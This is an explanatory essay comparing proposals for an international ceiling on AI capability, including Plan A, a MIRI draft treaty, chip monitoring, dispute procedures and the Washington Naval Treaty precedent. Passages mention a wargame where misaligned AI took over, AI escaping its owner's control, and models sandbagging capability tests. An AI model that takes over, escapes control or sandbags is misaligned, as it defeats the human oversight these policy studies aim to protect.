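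Neither approach fits a fixed ceiling perfectly. Davidson's plan still raises each model's capability, though more slowly, so countries would eventually have to restrain software as well. If they froze both, more efficient programs could still increase the number of instances, but far less than a hundredfold increase in chips would. Supporters of a ceiling would then give up much of the abundance they hoped to get from large collectives. Countries could compromise by letting the number of chips grow only as fast as inspectors' ability to monitor them and, if necessary, shut them down.

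A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed going further by dismantling the supply chain for advanced chips, including the machines that make them. The commenter expects rebuilding it to take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a failed agreement. Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a small covert project would matter more if nobody else had many chips.

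The group's own exercises show another way a limit on computing could fail. In about ten games that began with the United States and China interested in a deal like Plan A, results were better on average than in the group's standard games. But in one recent game, players cut the computing power for AI development without monitoring how developers used the rest. They made little progress on alignment for several years, then a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls this happening roughly twice. The players' choices are weak evidence about what real governments would do, but any long agreement would have to survive changes of president.

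### A stricter draft treaty

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Like Plan A, it relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. But countries would halt dangerous advances much earlier, rather than raising capability to the level of top experts and holding it there. The halt would last until they could continue safely, and people could keep using existing AI that was safe.

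The draft would ban any new training run above 10^24 operations, and any further training of an existing model above 10^23. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers could train models under supervision. Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher than the draft's upper limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared, monitored site. At the speed used above, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group small enough to be exempt from this rule could not quickly carry out a forbidden run.

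Inspectors would track chips from the factory and check what their owners used them for. They could also demand access to suspicious sites, and governments would share intelligence about possible violations. These checks resemble Plan A's, but inspectors would look for large training runs rather than test whether each model was below a certain level, which would avoid most of the problems of elicitation and sandbagging.

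The draft would also outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, because algorithms are becoming more efficient. If they kept improving sixfold a year, then in about two years and seven months a run of 10^24 operations could achieve what takes 10^26 today. Plan A publishes such research and regulates its use, whereas the institute's draft would make the research a crime. Inspectors would have to monitor what scientists study as well as what machines do, which would be hard to do reliably and a heavy burden on a free society.

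Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist, and that advances in AI or in how developers build it could make the agreement less effective. The world would also give up the medicines and economic growth that more capable systems might provide. Kokotajlo objects to such a shutdown mainly because he thinks it probably wouldn't last. He says that if he became convinced countries could keep a stable deal for decades, that would be a strong argument for something much closer to a shutdown.

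A government choosing between the two plans therefore has to judge which danger is greater. The institute's limits keep models further from dangerous capabilities, while Plan A gives countries more reason to stay in the agreement and provides better AI for alignment research. If expert-level instances could not be controlled, Plan A's ceiling would be too high no matter how well countries enforced it.

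### Settling disputes

Plan A says much more about how countries could punish each other than about how they would agree on what to forbid. In its scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators think this is acceptable, but American ones want to ban it. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States.

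*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical forum post, objects that this is hardly an agreement. Treaties normally narrow disputes by setting procedures, such as those of the World Trade Organization. Without such procedures, governments would hesitate to give a rival the power to cripple their economies. The critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project was dangerous. A country might also destroy its rival's chips for unrelated reasons, such as its own economy depending less on chips.

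Kokotajlo replied that openness combined with the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure. He worries most that regulators will approve a system they wrongly think is safe. A numerical ceiling would settle some disputes in advance, since a model over the limit would be illegal however safe its developer said it was. But the countries would still need a way to choose the tests, update them and decide close cases. They could appoint a technical panel with equal numbers from each side, and agree to stop training whenever the panel is split. A country could abuse that rule by objecting to everything its rival built, but a disagreement would lead to a delay rather than the loss of data centres.

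Before settling such details, the two countries would have to agree on their relative positions. Mowshowitz's survey of reactions includes the argument that China might accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that kept it behind. American politicians might insist on keeping China behind. A shared ceiling should help because it sets the same limit on each instance in both countries, but they would still have to negotiate how many instances each could run.

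### If much less hardware were enough

An efficient new algorithm could defeat every plan that depends on counting chips. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers will probably find a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A would make it public. For example, a method that cut computation a hundredfold would reduce a run of 10^26 operations to 10^24. A group of 128 H100s could finish the smaller run in about seven and a half months, and almost any government could hide that many chips.

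One reader proposed restricting what researchers may publish and teach, as governments already do with some military technology. Kokotajlo answered that such limits on speech would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI was safe. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of the method. Each could run it secretly, so the agreement would depend on both being too afraid to try.

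Plan A expects regulators to slow algorithmic progress, and one co-author has conceded that publication alone would not remove companies' reasons to innovate. The team also thinks that sudden leaps that need little computing power have been rare. But an agreement meant to last ten years or more has to survive even one. Alexander accepts that once people can train dangerous AI on university-scale hardware, no agreement can work without trust. Supporters of a ceiling that relied on chip inspections would therefore need to set a date by which they expected to have a better method.

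### The warship precedent

Governments have limited the size of individual machines before. In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships. The treaty let Britain keep HMS *Hood*, which was already over the limit. A ceiling on AI might similarly exempt models already in service.

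The treaty's rules for cruisers, which were smaller warships, were closer to a per-instance ceiling. No cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked. All five countries were soon building cruisers at or near the limit. They did not agree to restrict the total number or tonnage of cruisers until 1930, and then France and Italy stayed out of that part of the agreement. The limit on each ship had moved the competition to numbers, and a limit on each AI instance would probably do the same.

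The countries had no right to inspect one another's ships. They told each other the size of new ships and relied on naval attachés and spies to check. Italy's *Zara*-class cruisers exceeded the limit by more than a tenth. Japan designed its *Mogami* class with guns small enough for the later rules, on mountings that could take larger ones, and fitted the larger guns after the limits had lapsed.

The Washington Naval Treaty survived minor cheating but ended because Japan thought its smaller share of battleships was unfair. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty expired two years later. In 1937, Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and in 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit to 45,000 tons. The treaty had restrained battleships for almost 15 years, longer than Plan A needs its agreement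 to last.

An AI ceiling would be harder to keep than a limit on battleships. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreigners could watch, and a second took as long as the first. A developer could train a forbidden model indoors within months and copy it in minutes. There were no naval inspectors, but they could have measured a ship's weight in a dock, and no test measures a model's capability nearly as well. However, a ship over the limit did not endanger the navy that built it. If AI above the ceiling might escape its owner's control, and a country's leaders believe in that danger, they have a reason to obey that the naval powers lacked.

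### Where talks between the two governments stood

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI but had not announced anything close to a ceiling. After a September summit, the American government said the two countries would hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to the Axios article *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

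Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained that promise.

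A commitment to keep humans in control of weapons would not limit AI capability. An army could keep a person in charge of every decision to fire while its suppliers built models far above expert level. The incident channel is more relevant to a capability ceiling, because governments that report escapes and break-ins to each other would get practice sharing embarrassing information, which any inspection system requires.

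Kokotajlo now thinks Plan A should have started with American regulation and only then turned to China. A government that has already restrained its own companies can ask its rival to match a real sacrifice rather than trust a promise. He would open talks at the same time and aim to settle within weeks how China would match the American rules, so that the United States would not hold back alone for long.
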